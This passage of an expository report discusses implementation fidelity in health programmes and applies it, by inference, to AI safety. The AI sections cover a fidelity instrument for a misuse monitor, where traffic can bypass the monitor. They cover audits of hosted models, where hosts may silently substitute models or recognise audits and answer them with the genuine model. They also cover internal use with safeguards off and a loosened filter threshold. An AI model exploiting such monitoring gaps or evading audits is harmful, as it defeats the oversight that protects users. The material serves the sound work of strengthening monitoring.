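A programme may also work without every component if staff deliver the essential ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest identifying these by comparing fidelity and outcomes across several studies of the same intervention. Until someone has done this, they advise delivering the whole intervention as designed.

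### Building an instrument

In *Development and Evaluation of a Component Level Implementation Fidelity Rating System*, Holtrop, Miller and colleagues (2020) built an instrument for rating fidelity to GenerationPMTO, a course that teaches parents to manage children's behaviour without harsh punishment. They started with eight components from the course's manuals and research, such as setting limits and monitoring a child's activities. They wrote items for each component and described how an observer could recognise each item. The course's developer and other experts reviewed the list.

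Raters watched whole sessions and scored each item from 0 (not at all) to 6 (extensively), based on how often and how thoroughly it came up. In a pilot on 18 sessions, two researchers disagreed badly about 15 items, so they re-examined those and rewrote some. The finished instrument has 76 items.

Holtrop and colleagues then applied it to videos of 184 sessions from a trial in the 1990s. They chose old recordings because the course had no formal fidelity manual at the time, so delivery varied. Without that variation, the scores couldn't predict anything. Agreement between raters averaged 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was only 0.38 for one component, "positive involvement", and Holtrop and colleagues advise against using that component until someone revises it. For five components, the observers' scores correlated with the course leaders' reports of how they had spent the session,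 at between 0.63 and 0.82.

The most important check is whether fidelity scores predict outcomes. Holtrop and colleagues tested 21 links between a component's score and parents' later behaviour. Eight were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. But the correlations were only 0.15 to 0.21, which means each accounted for about 2% to 4% of the variation between parents. Parents in the same course group shared one fidelity score, and there were at most 14 groups, so the evidence is probably weaker than the number of parents suggests.

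The instrument is expensive to use, too. Rating 247 hours of video took 380 hours, not counting the raters' training.

### Intravenous iron in Nigeria

Many pregnant women with iron deficiency anaemia cannot tolerate high doses of iron tablets. A single drip of ferric carboxymaltose is an alternative, but staff have to calculate the dose and be ready for an allergic reaction. *Implementation fidelity of intravenous ferric carboxymaltose administration for iron deficiency anaemia* (Akinajo, Sidney Annerstedt and colleagues, 2024) used Carroll's framework to measure how closely staff at 11 Nigerian health facilities in a trial followed the protocol.

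A checklist based on the trial's manual, the drug's package insert and earlier research covered 10 components considered essential for safety. One component was a set of nine emergency supplies, each checked separately, so the 10 components made 18 items. The correct dose and 30 minutes of observation afterwards brought the total to 20. Trained observers watched every second administration, 254 in all, and marked each item as done, partly done or not done.

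| Part of adherence | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Most neglected check: oxygen mask at hand | 73.6% |
| Content | Vital signs checked after the drip | 91.7% |
| Dose | Correct amount drawn up | 99.6% |
| Duration | Patient watched for at least 30 minutes | 95.3% |
| Coverage | Eligible women who received the drip | 100% |
| Whole protocol | All 20 checks done | 66.5% |

The abstract gives 63% for the whole protocol, possibly by mistake, since 63% is also the share of observations that came from secondary hospitals.

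Measured fidelity depends heavily on the scoring rule. Primary health centres had a median content score of 97.8%, but their staff completed every check in only 36% of administrations. An average score suits an intervention whose parts each do some good independently, while an all-or-nothing score is better when a single omission can be fatal.

The individual shares also show that most lapses fell on the same administrations. If lapses were unrelated, all 20 checks would have been completed in only 18% of administrations, the product of the 20 shares. The actual figure was 66.5%, close to the maximum possible of 73.6%, the share for the most neglected check. One centre in Kano scored only 37% on emergency supplies, while several other facilities followed the protocol almost perfectly. Helping a few facilities would do more than giving all of them new training.

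In interviews, 14 staff explained many of the lapses. At one hospital the emergency drugs were on another floor until the trial team provided a cupboard. Nurses with several patients at once hurried the counselling, and women who had waited for hours refused the final check. Some staff saw no need to confirm the emergency supplies each time because they knew where to find them.

That last habit would probably look harmless in any comparison of outcomes. Severe reactions to the drug occur in fewer than one patient in 1,000, so 254 administrations would most likely include none, with or without an oxygen mask. When a harm is rare, researchers have to use what they know about how it happens to decide which components are essential.

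The 66.5% is probably higher than routine care would achieve. The trial paid for research nurses, repeated the training every few months and sent staff monthly feedback. The staff could also see the observers.

### Whether fidelity predicts outcomes

*Implementation Matters* (Durlak and DuPre, 2008) drew on more than 500 studies of prevention and health-promotion programmes, mostly for young people. Of the 59 studies that related delivery to results, about three-quarters found that better delivery was associated with better results on at least half of the outcomes. Akinajo and colleagues cite the review's findings that programmes had succeeded without perfect delivery, at about 60% fidelity, and that few had exceeded 80%.

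Psychotherapy studies, by contrast, have found little relationship on average between fidelity and patients' improvement. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome*, combined 36 studies and found that improvement had an average correlation of only 0.02 with how closely therapists followed the prescribed method and 0.07 with how skilfully they applied it. Neither correlation differed clearly from zero.

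The two reviews are compatible if differences in fidelity matter most when fidelity is low. Trial therapists usually have training and supervision, so their adherence may vary too little to affect results, whereas schools may deliver anything from nearly all of a programme's lessons to very few. Almost none of this evidence comes from assigning fidelity at random, so the results may also be biased. Good therapists may depart from the manual when a patient isn't improving, which would hide a real benefit of adherence. A well-run school might deliver a programme properly and also get better results for other reasons, which would make fidelity look more important than it is.

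### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. Staff carried out all six basic safety measures for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards, so outcomes improved even though delivery was still far from complete.

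Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The result is compatible with a reduction of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but not with the halving at the eight hospitals.

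Hospitals had reported very high use of the checklist. In an editorial published with the study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the most likely explanation for the study's result was that many teams had not really used it. Ticking the boxes protects patients only if the team does what the items describe, and Leape thought three months was too short for hospitals to learn to do that.

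There is good evidence that records of use can be misleading. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, watched 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed 100% compliance with the pre-incision part of the checklist. No team completed all 13 items, and the average was 4. The course leaders in Holtrop's study, by contrast, reported their sessions fairly accurately, perhaps because nobody was going to publish the figures or hold them to a target.

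Even so, Leape's explanation remains unproven for Ontario, because nobody observed a sample of operations across the 101 hospitals. Supporters of any failed intervention can say that people did not really use it. The eight-hospital study may also have overstated the benefit, because it had no separate control group and its hospitals had volunteered. Observers in Ontario's operating theatres could have distinguished between these explanations, but only if they had recorded fidelity before anyone knew the death rates.

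RE-AIM, a reporting frame that Glasgow, Vogt and Boles proposed in 1999, makes such omissions easier to notice. It asks for five results:

- reach: the share of the intended people who take part, and how they differ from the rest
- effectiveness: the effect on outcomes, including harmful ones
- adoption: the share of organisations and staff who take the intervention up
- implementation: how consistently they deliver it, and at what cost
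- maintenance: whether delivery and benefits last

In Ontario, adoption was nearly universal and reported reach was high, but effectiveness was small or absent. Implementation could have been assessed only from the hospitals' own reports, and three months of data could provide little evidence about maintenance.

### A fidelity instrument for an AI monitor

The instrument below applies Carroll's framework to an AI monitor by inference, and its specifications are invented. The monitor scans conversations for signs that a user is preparing a cyberattack and sends alerts to human reviewers, who can suspend the user's account.

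| Part of adherence | Item | Specification | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Model version | Same as in the laboratory test | Identifier stored with each request |
| Content | Monitor version and threshold | Same as in the laboratory test | Configuration log |
| Content | Alerts reviewed | All | Review queue, plus a re-check of a sample |
| Content | Time to response | Under one hour | Times of alert and decision |
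| Frequency | Messages read | Every message | Monitor's log |
| Duration | Length of conversation read | From beginning to end | Monitor's log |
| Coverage | Share of traffic | Every route into the model | Monitor's count against the servers' count |

The dose for a single conversation consists of the frequency and duration of monitoring. A monitor that reads only the opening messages gives a long conversation a small dose, however many conversations it covers. The servers' count of conversations has to come from a system independent of the monitor, because the monitor has no record of traffic that bypasses it.

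Logs correspond to the hospital records in Levy's study. They can show that a reviewer closed an alert in 40 seconds, but not whether the reviewer read the conversation. Evaluators can come closest to direct observation by planting test conversations in the live system, without telling the reviewers, and following each one to the end.

Suppose a company plants 200 conversations that should each lead to a suspension. Sixty of them bypass the monitor or are checked with the wrong version or threshold. The monitor runs as specified on the other 140 and flags 112. Reviewers act on 70 of these within the hour, so the system stops 35% of the planted attacks in time. In the terms that Pérez and colleagues use, 28 of the 130 losses are intervention failures, because the monitor ran as specified but missed the attack. The other 102 are implementation failures. If all else stayed the same, a monitor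 that never missed an attack would raise the number stopped from 70 to about 88, while perfect delivery of the existing monitor would raise it to 160. Because the company follows the same 200 conversations throughout, it doesn't have to assume anything about whether failures at different steps are related.

Before the company relies on such an instrument, two auditors should score the same week independently, as Holtrop's raters did. The company must also choose a scoring rule. *Evaluating the implementation fidelity to a successful nurse-led model (INTERCARE)*, which studied a programme that reduced emergency hospital admissions from nursing homes, defines fidelity as meeting a set of minimum requirements for each core element. The same rule would suit the monitor, because a high score for prompt reviews can't make up for a route that nobody monitors.

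Companies could then test more rigorously than health researchers usually can whether fidelity predicts protection. A company could randomly vary how quickly reviewers see the planted alerts and measure how much each hour of delay reduces protection, without exposing anyone to a real attack. The planted conversations would still represent only the attacks the company had thought of.

### Does a hosted model match its reference weights?

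Researchers have already worked on one row of the table, the model version. Many companies use open-weight models through hosting providers, which run them on their own computers and answer requests through an API. A safety test of the developer's published weights is weak evidence about a hosted copy that differs from them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) points out that hosts offer nominally identical models with different levels of compression and different "safety wrappers", the software that screens requests or answers.

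Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a statistical comparison of two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and calculates how far apart the two sets are:

distance² = (average similarity between two of the host's answers) + (average similarity between two reference answers) − 2 × (average similarity between a host's answer and a reference answer)

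If both sets come from the same model, answers are about as similar across the sets as within them, so the distance is close to zero. The auditor checks whether the distance is larger than chance would produce. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the best version of the test typically detected an alteration about three times in four (a median power of 77.4% across various alterations). In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses that accept requests) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

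A difference need not be dangerous or dishonest. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes several causes. An honest host may run the right weights on different software. Other hosts may compress the model without saying so, send only some requests to an altered copy, or substitute another model and report it under the name the customer requested. A host that recognises audits and answers them with the genuine model is the hardest to catch.

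*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to make audits harder to recognise by avoiding specially constructed patterns of requests. For each prompt, the test takes one answer from the host and several from the reference model, and ranks the host's answer among them. If the models are the same, the host's answer is equally likely to have any rank. Over many prompts, too many high or low ranks reveal a different model.

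These tests are less reliable when a host replaces only some of the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the method of Gao and colleagues did no better than chance when a host replaced 20% of the answers. The method also did poorly at detecting compression in smaller models. It could also raise false alarms about a reputable host, because the same weights can produce noticeably different answers on different serving software.

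The number of requests an auditor needs grows quickly as substitution gets rarer. Let *ε* be the share of requests that go to the altered copy, *q* the chance that one of its answers gives it away, and *δ* the acceptable risk of missing it. After *m* requests the chance of having seen no giveaway is (1 − *εq*)^*m*. Setting this equal to *δ* gives, for small *εq*, the formula in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026):

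*m* ≈ ln(1/*δ*) / (*εq*)

With *q* = 10% and *δ* = 5%, the auditor needs about 30 requests if the host alters every answer, 150 if it alters a fifth of them, and 1,500 if it alters one in fifty. The test also flags faithful copies about 5% of the time, so a single flag proves little and a real audit would need more requests. The paper detected 4-bit copies of models whose reference version used 16 bits, but how easily depended on the model and the prompts. Detecting such copies matters for safety because some models refuse noticeably fewer dangerous requests at 4 bits.

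Some auditors may only want to know whether a model has changed since last week. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that most changes to hosted models go unmonitored because existing audits cost too much to repeat regularly. Their method requests a single token and compares, over time, the probabilities the model assigns to the possible tokens. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. It needs no reference copy, so it also works on closed models if the host reveals the probabilities, but it can't show whether the model was the right one to begin with.

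### Moonshot's checks on outside providers

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models and checks how well other providers run them. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), it explained that Kimi K2's performance varied between providers and that customers had no easy way to compare them. The original check concerns tool calls, the structured messages a model uses to operate other software. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the program runs Moonshot's own set of prompts on the provider's service, then compares when the model calls a tool, and what the call contains, with results from Moonshot's official service.

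The same weights can behave very differently in different software. On Moonshot's service, K2 made 1,286 tool calls in response to 4,000 requests, and none broke the required format. An engineer then ran the published weights on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and describes the first results as "broken" in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. Checking only the weights would not have revealed the problem.

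Moonshot later expanded the check. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported to wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next word. Moonshot made its own service enforce the right values, but further testing still found widespread differences between hosts. The new version has six tests:

- whether the host enforces the required settings
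- a five-minute test of reading text in images
- a broader test of image input
- competition mathematics, whose long answers expose faults that short ones hide
- tool calls
- a full programming task

The evaluation takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models, so they can check their software before customers use it, and plans to publish a table of the hosts' results. In Carroll's terms, these are support strategies as well as measurements. The public table could cause the same problem Ontario had with reported compliance, since a host that knows the tests can prepare for them.

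The six tests measure only whether the model works, so a host could pass them with no safety filter, or with a model that had lost some of its refusals. Developers could add a fixed set of dangerous requests to the same program and compare the host's refusals with those of the official service, though this is an inference from how the check works. Those requests would test the model and any filter between it and the user. Testing human review of alerts would still require planted conversations.

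### Coverage inside AI companies

Audits of hosted models examine the traffic of paying customers, but developers also use their models themselves, often before release. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that two researchers at the think tank GovAI warned that developers often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described monitoring as part of the company's approach to risk from training to deployment.

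A coverage figure for such a system depends on which model activity the company counts in the total. A monitor that reads every customer conversation covers 100% of customer traffic, but may cover none of the training runs, evaluations and internal agent work where a new model first acts. Requests are also a poor unit for comparing these stages, because an internal agent may work for hours on one instruction with access to the company's own computers. For each stage, a company could instead report the share of model actions that its monitor read and the share of alerts that a person reviewed in time. These figures would still be self-reported, like Ontario's compliance rates, unless someone outside the monitoring team could count the unmonitored actions.

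## Recording adaptations and judging their effect

Fidelity scores count every departure from an intervention's specification as a shortfall, even if the change was an improvement. Implementation researchers disagree about how often such changes do harm. In the traditional view, an intervention is expected to lose benefit when it moves from trials to routine use (a "voltage drop") and when staff depart from the tested protocol ("program drift"). The usual remedy is a detailed manual and regular checks that staff follow it. COMMIT, an American project to help people stop smoking, gave local staff a manual of several hundred pages.

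In *The dynamic sustainability framework*, Chambers, Glasgow and Stange (2013) reject both expectations as untested assumptions. The version that worked under a trial's unusual conditions may fit poorly elsewhere, and holding staff to it may preserve the poor fit. Chambers and colleagues want organisations to keep tracking the intervention, the setting where it is delivered and the wider system of laws, markets and patients, and to adjust the intervention as these change. They compare this to software, where users expect each release to improve on the last, and to the flu vaccine, which manufacturers update every season.

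The paper contains no outcome data and presents its principles as hypotheses for others to test. Chambers and colleagues sometimes reject voltage drop altogether and sometimes say only that it is not inevitable. The paired studies of physical activity programmes fit the milder claim better, because the measured effect shrank in seven of the nine comparisons and grew in the other two.

### A programme that lost its family hour

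The Strengthening Families Programme is a well-known case of apparently harmful drift. In the original American version, groups of 10–12 families meet weekly for seven weeks to prevent substance misuse among children aged 10–14. Parents and children spend the first hour apart and the second practising new skills together. The Swedish version dropped the family hour in six of the seven weeks and taught the children at school in classes of 25–30. Only 47% of the parents attended at least one session.

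A randomised trial of the Swedish version found no effect on drunkenness, smoking or drug use. Segrott, Holliday and colleagues (2014) argue in *Cultural adaptation and intervention integrity* that the Swedish team made these changes mainly because of staffing and cost, and may have removed the part that made the programme work.

A later trial in Wales weakens that explanation. Segrott, Gillespie and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of the Strengthening Families Programme in the UK*, randomised 715 families. The British version had new videos and wording but kept the family hour, and observers judged that staff had mostly or fully covered 77% of the activities they watched. Two years later, 26.4% of young people in the programme group and 24.6% in the control group had drunk alcohol in the past month, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A Polish trial found no effect either.

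The Swedish version might therefore have failed even with the family hour. The programme's developers had led all three main American trials, and critics had questioned the analysis, so the reported effect may have been too high. To show that an adaptation made the programme less effective, researchers would have to test the adapted and original versions in the same place.

Findings on how adherence relates to results are also mixed for parenting programmes. *The Association Between Facilitator Competent Adherence and Outcomes in Parenting Programs* covers one study of an American programme that measured drift directly and found that children's behaviour improved less where staff's adherence declined over time.

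### Evidence for adapting

The broadest evidence for adaptation is *Novel programs, international adoptions, or contextual adaptations* (Hasson, Sundell and colleagues, 2014), a conference abstract that compares 158 German and 139 Swedish studies of social and psychological programmes. In both countries, programmes imported without changes had some effect but were the least effective group. Adapted programmes did better, and locally invented programmes were the most effective or close to it. The comparison accounts for study design and sample size, but the programmes differed in many other ways. The inventors of the local programmes may also have run many of the trials themselves, which tends to produce better results.

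Adapting a programme does not guarantee that it will work. *Exploring Cultural Adaptations*, a review of programmes on adolescent mental health and substance use, found that 11 of the 20 adapted programmes tested in randomised trials were effective.

Hospital at Home shows what continuous adaptation looks like in practice. The service treats people at home who would otherwise need a hospital bed, for example with intravenous antibiotics for pneumonia. Siu, Zimbroff and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of adapting Hospital at Home to facilitate implementation and sustainment*, followed it for 33 months at a group of New York hospitals. The team kept five core components from earlier trials:

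- patients who needed hospital admission
- hospital-level treatment at home
- daily visits by a nurse
- home visits by a doctor or nurse practitioner
- help available at any hour

The team made 16 listed adaptations around these components. It accepted patients with more kinds of illness, added 30 days of follow-up care, replaced some home visits with video calls, and used paramedics for urgent visits. It also designed new admission procedures for each hospital that joined.

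Siu and colleagues found no significant trend in length of stay, readmissions, emergency visits or patients' ratings among 295 patients over nine quarters. The average stay of 3.2 days matched that in a 2005 study of the original model. The odds that a patient had to move to a hospital during treatment rose by 9% per quarter, which doubles the odds between the first and the ninth quarter, though Siu and colleagues call the effect small. They expected a rise because clinicians began with simpler cases and took on more complex ones as they gained experience.

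Siu and colleagues conclude that adaptation may have avoided both drift and voltage drop. The evidence for this is weak. The median quarter had only 33 patients, and the results for readmission are compatible with anything from a 44% fall in the odds to an 85% rise over the nine quarters. The analysis also leaves out 264 patients who received rehabilitation at home and 41 who stayed under observation for one night, so it covers about half of the people treated. The trend analysis has no control group. If ordinary hospital care improved during those years, the benefit of Hospital at Home could have shrunk while its own results stayed level. Siu and colleagues also could not separate the effect of any one adaptation from the effects of the other 15.

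### Mapping the changes in INFANT

INFANT, an Australian programme, teaches parents about feeding, active play and screen time for babies. *Mapping intervention components from a randomized controlled trial to scale-up* (Marshall, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) compared the version in the original trial of 542 families with the one local services now deliver across Victoria.

| Feature | Trial, 2008–2010 | Scale-up, from 2020 |
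|---|---|---|
| Group sessions | Six of 2 hours | Four of 1.5 hours |
| Staff | Research dietitians | Dietitians, nurses, midwives and others |
| Between sessions | Newsletters, a DVD, and items such as balls and pedometers | A mobile app |
| Parents | First-time parents | Any parents, if the local service chooses |

The time parents spent in groups fell from 12 hours to 6. Marshall and colleagues also recorded the reasons. Parents were returning to work earlier, services had few staff to spare, and nobody would pay for thousands of pedometers.

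To find out whether the adapted programme had kept its active parts, two coders independently searched the materials for 93 recognised behaviour-change techniques, such as setting goals or demonstrating a skill. Among the techniques aimed at children's behaviour, the group sessions used the same 15 in both versions, while the materials for use between sessions went from 14 to 27, almost entirely because of the app.

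This is a careful description of a plan, with no data yet on what services deliver or whether children benefit. The coders recorded only whether a technique appeared, so one that parents practise at every session counts the same as one mentioned once. They also agreed least about the app, which contained most of the new techniques. INFANT's record is still valuable because, if the effect shrinks at scale, researchers will have a dated list of possible causes written before the result was known.

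### When drift keeps a service open

In Lagos, Nigeria, primary care clinics have offered treatment for depression, psychosis and epilepsy since 2013. About 30% of the staff leave each year, and 30% of clinics run out of medicines in any given month. Adewuya, Ola and colleagues surveyed 130 officials, staff and patients, interviewed 70 people and spent three months observing five clinics for *Exploring contextual barriers and facilitators to sustaining mental health integration* (2025).

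In four of the five, experienced staff had started teaching newcomers the protocols without waiting for official training. Pharmacy assistants advised patients about their medicines, and data clerks did first screenings when nobody else was available. Adewuya and colleagues argue that such drift kept the service running. They propose the term "functional fidelity" for keeping an intervention's core outcomes while letting its procedures vary. They would accept a change only if it preserves effectiveness and patient safety, is made because of a real shortage rather than for convenience, and comes with monitoring and advice from the people affected.

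These are sensible conditions, but the study could not check the first because it did not measure patients' health. Its main statistical outcome was a questionnaire score, measured once, for how sustainable the programme seemed. Leadership was the strongest positive predictor of that score, but the leadership rating apparently came from the same questionnaire, which would make some correlation automatic. The study also reports simplified assessments and inappropriate referrals by poorly trained staff. It supports the claim that improvisation can keep a clinic open, but not the claim that patients get equally good care.

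### What FRAME records

Settling most of these disputes requires knowing exactly what changed. *The FRAME* (Stirman, Baumann and Miller, 2019) provides a standard form for recording this. The form draws on 170 articles, interviews with 55 mental health workers and managers, and advice from researchers and practitioners. FRAME uses "modification" for any change and "adaptation" only for planned ones, whereas "adaptation" here covers both planned and unplanned changes.

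The form's eight parts record when and how the change happened, whether it was planned, who decided on it, what changed, for whom, in what way, whether it preserved the core components, and why it was made. The reason includes both the goal and the circumstances. Stirman and colleagues expect a change that saves money to have different results from one that helps patients take part, even if both shorten a session. A change counts as planned if it comes from a systematic review during delivery, and as unplanned if staff improvise it.

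For core components, the possible codes are "fidelity-consistent", "fidelity-inconsistent" and "unknown". "Unknown" is for changes where neither theory nor evidence shows whether the altered part matters.

The form depends on honest and well-informed reporting. Therapists may not notice changing a treatment, and observers who could notice are expensive. People may also judge their own changes too generously. *Examining cultural adaptations of the savvy caregiver program for Korean American caregivers* used FRAME to record 32 changes to a course for people looking after relatives with dementia, and its team coded all 32 as fidelity-consistent. That may be correct, but it would be more convincing coming from an outside judge.

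### Finding the core components

Judging whether a change preserved the core requires knowing what the core is. Health researchers increasingly distinguish a component's function (its purpose) from its form (the activity that carries it out). *Improving Comparative Effectiveness Research of Complex Health Interventions* describes a diabetes programme in which one function is to make sure that patients and clinicians discuss blood-sugar readings taken at home. A phone call, a paper diary or an app could serve this function, so a clinic could replace one with another.

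*Development of a method for Making Optimal Decisions for Intervention Flexibility* turns the idea into a table with three columns: the problems an intervention addresses, the functions that solve them, and the forms those functions take. People adapting the intervention fill in the table from manuals, research and conversations with the developers. They may then change the forms, as long as every function still has at least one form.

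This procedure requires a theory of how the intervention works. The Swedish researchers believed they had kept all of the Strengthening Families Programme's core content, and their version did cover the same topics, but it left out the family hour. That omission is serious if the programme works by having families practise together, but matters much less if it works by informing parents.

A theory about which components matter can also be wrong. *A typology of useful evidence* describes an online mindfulness course with several supposed core components, of which only one, "acting with awareness", explained the results. Researchers can test components by removing them, but six components, each present or absent, make 64 possible versions. Segrott and colleagues therefore recommend screening the components first, then finding the right dose of each, and running a full trial only on the resulting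 version.

Some experts doubt that core and optional parts can be separated at all. The panel in *How can we adapt complex population health interventions for new contexts* asked why designers would include activities that contribute nothing, and argued that an intervention's parts depend on each other and on the setting. *Contextual adaptation, implementation, and outcomes of individual placement and support* describes an employment programme that fits this view. The programme scored well on several key principles, including rapid job search, but local adaptations had unintended effects on its clients' outcomes.

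### A FRAME record for a relaxed filter

The rest of this section applies these ideas to AI by inference, using invented examples. Suppose a company's filter gives each answer a danger score from 0 to 1 and blocks any that score above 0.5. Chemistry teachers complain that it blocks answers to ordinary questions, so the company raises the threshold to 0.7.

| Part of FRAME | Entry |
|---|---|
| When and how | Four months after release, by editing a configuration file |
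| Planned or unplanned | Unplanned, in response to complaints |
| Who decided | The product manager, who told the safety team the next day |
| What changed | The blocking threshold, from 0.5 to 0.7 |
| For whom | All business customers, but not users of the public chatbot |
| Nature of the change | Loosening, with nothing added or removed |
| Core components preserved | Unknown until a retest |
| Why | Goal: fewer refusals of harmless requests. Circumstances: complaints from teachers, and a large customer threatening to leave |

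The company then retests the filter on labelled examples. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches 95% of dangerous answers and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. At 0.7, it catches 88% and wrongly blocks 0.3%. In a million conversations, of which 100 would produce a dangerous answer, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 means the filter wrongly blocks about 7,000 fewer harmless answers and misses 7 more dangerous ones.

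Whether the change preserved the core depends on what the designers specified. If the filter's function was to stop at least 90% of dangerous answers, the new threshold does not preserve the core. If its function was to stop at least 85%, the threshold counts as form, and the company was free to change it. If nobody set a minimum, the entry stays "unknown" even after the retest.

Stirman and colleagues warn against confusing the effect of a change with the effect of whatever prompted it. If the complaints came from a rush of teachers at the start of term, refusals would have fallen a few weeks later at either threshold. To avoid this mistake, the company can run the same stored conversations through the filter at both thresholds.

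### Exact logs and unknown ingredients

Such a replay is an advantage over medicine, where nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Siu and colleagues could not isolate the effect of any of their 16 adaptations, but an AI team can replay its records with one change at a time. The team can also check its logs, rather than rely on memory, to see which threshold, filter and model handled each request, and it can restore the old threshold within minutes.

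Replay is exact only up to the first answer that differs, because the user might then have asked something else. Restoring a setting doesn't undo the dangerous answers people have already received or what attackers learned in the meantime.

Safety training is harder to judge than a filter because a developer can list every training example and method it used without knowing which of them produced the model's refusals. In the fine-tuning experiments, training on as few as 100 harmless examples removed many refusals, although nobody had changed anything that looked like a safety component. For most changes to a safety-trained model, the accurate FRAME code would be "unknown". A developer could search for the core by training 64 versions of a small model, but probably not of its largest one, and the core might differ between the two.

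The continuous improvement that Chambers and colleagues recommend also needs balanced feedback. Hospital at Home's managers saw monthly figures both for patients who got worse and for those who did well. An AI company hears quickly from users whose harmless requests it refused, but seldom from someone who got help with a weapon. If it keeps changing its filter in response to complaints, each change may look like an improvement while protection declines. Adewuya and colleagues' first condition, evidence that safety has not suffered, is therefore the hardest for an AI company to meet and the most important.

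### Retesting after a model change

An updated flu vaccine protects people in the same way as the old one, but a new AI model may differ from its predecessor in ways nobody has listed. Models are also replaced often. Four new leading models appeared during Hong and colleagues' biology trial. How much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on where the safety technique operates.

Evidence about safety training applies only to the model that was trained. Developers who use the same training method on a new model have some reason to expect similar refusals, but they still need to measure them. A probe needs to be retrained and retested because the new model's internal computations are different. A filter that reads only text can stay in place, and its results on stored examples remain valid for those examples. But it may miss dangerous answers that the new model phrases differently or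 writes in languages the old model handled badly.

The filter's protective effect changes even if it still catches the same share of dangerous answers. Suppose that share is 90%. Without the filter, the old model would produce 10 dangerous answers per 100,000 conversations, so the filter prevents 9 and lets 1 through. A more capable model would produce 40, so the same filter prevents 36 and lets 4 through. The protective effect *P* and the harm that reaches people have both quadrupled, but a company that reported only the 90% would show no change.

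A company could use the following rules to decide when to retest.

| Change | Earlier evidence that still applies | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter threshold moved | The filter's scores for stored examples | Missed dangerous answers and wrongly blocked harmless ones, at both settings |
| Model fine-tuned or compressed | The filter's results on stored text | Refusals, and the filter on the changed model's answers |
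| New scaffold or language | Results for existing uses | The same safety test under the new condition |
| Model replaced | The filter's results on stored text | All safety techniques, with and without each one |
| No change for three months | Results against known attacks | New attacks |

The table includes the last row because attackers adapt even when the company does nothing. For any change not in the table, the FRAME code could determine the type of check. A change coded "fidelity-inconsistent" or "unknown" would need a test before release, and one coded "fidelity-consistent" would need a spot check by someone who did not make the change.

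Many of these tests take little work by medical standards. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a filter's miss rate from 5% to 10%, a team needs about 430 dangerous test examples for each version, or fewer if it tests both versions on the same examples. Testing with and without each technique takes more work, because the team needs an unprotected version of every new model.

Each test should compare the current system with both last month's version and the version the company originally tested. Ten successive changes that each remove 2% of a filter's remaining effect would probably all pass as negligible, but together they would remove 18% of the original effect.

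## Measuring effects in routine use, from vaccines to chatbots

Retesting an AI safety technique after each change shows how it handles examples that its developer chose. To measure how much harm the technique prevents among real users, the developer also needs to know how much would have occurred without it. Medical researchers have the same problem once a vaccine or drug is in general use and withholding it for a trial would be hard to justify. They use routine records to estimate how patients would have fared without it. An AI developer could apply some of their methods to production traffic, the real requests and responses of a deployed system.

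### Flu vaccines and the test-negative design

Comparing recorded flu cases in vaccinated and unvaccinated people can mislead, because vaccinated people may also be quicker to see a doctor, so their flu is more likely to be recorded. The test-negative design reduces this bias by studying only people who have sought care, as Ozasa and Fukushima explain in *Test-Negative Design Reduces Confounding by Healthcare-Seeking Attitude in Case-Control Studies* (2019).

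*Designs for Vaccine Studies* sets out the procedure. Researchers enrol patients who come to a clinic with flu-like symptoms and test all of them for flu. The patients who test negative show how common vaccination is among people who see a doctor with such symptoms. If the vaccine works, vaccination will be less common among those who test positive. The estimate is

effectiveness = 1 − odds ratio

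where the odds ratio is the odds of vaccination among patients with flu divided by the odds among patients without it.

*Northern Hemisphere 2025/26 influenza vaccine effectiveness* reports counts from one winter in Suzhou, China. Among patients with flu-like illness, 98 of the 4,032 who tested positive and 142 of the 4,423 who tested negative had been vaccinated. The odds ratio is (98/3,934) ÷ (142/4,281), or 0.75, which suggests that the vaccine was 25% effective. After adjustment for differences between patients, the paper's estimate is 48%, with a 95% interval of 31% to 61%.

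Age probably explains much of the difference. About 4.2% of schoolchildren were vaccinated, compared with 1.7% of other patients, and schoolchildren were also about twice as likely to test positive. Pooling all ages therefore makes the vaccine look less effective than it is. The same calculation for schoolchildren alone gives an effectiveness of 40%. *Interim vaccine effectiveness against influenza virus among outpatients, France* reports an estimate of 36% for that winter, using the same design.

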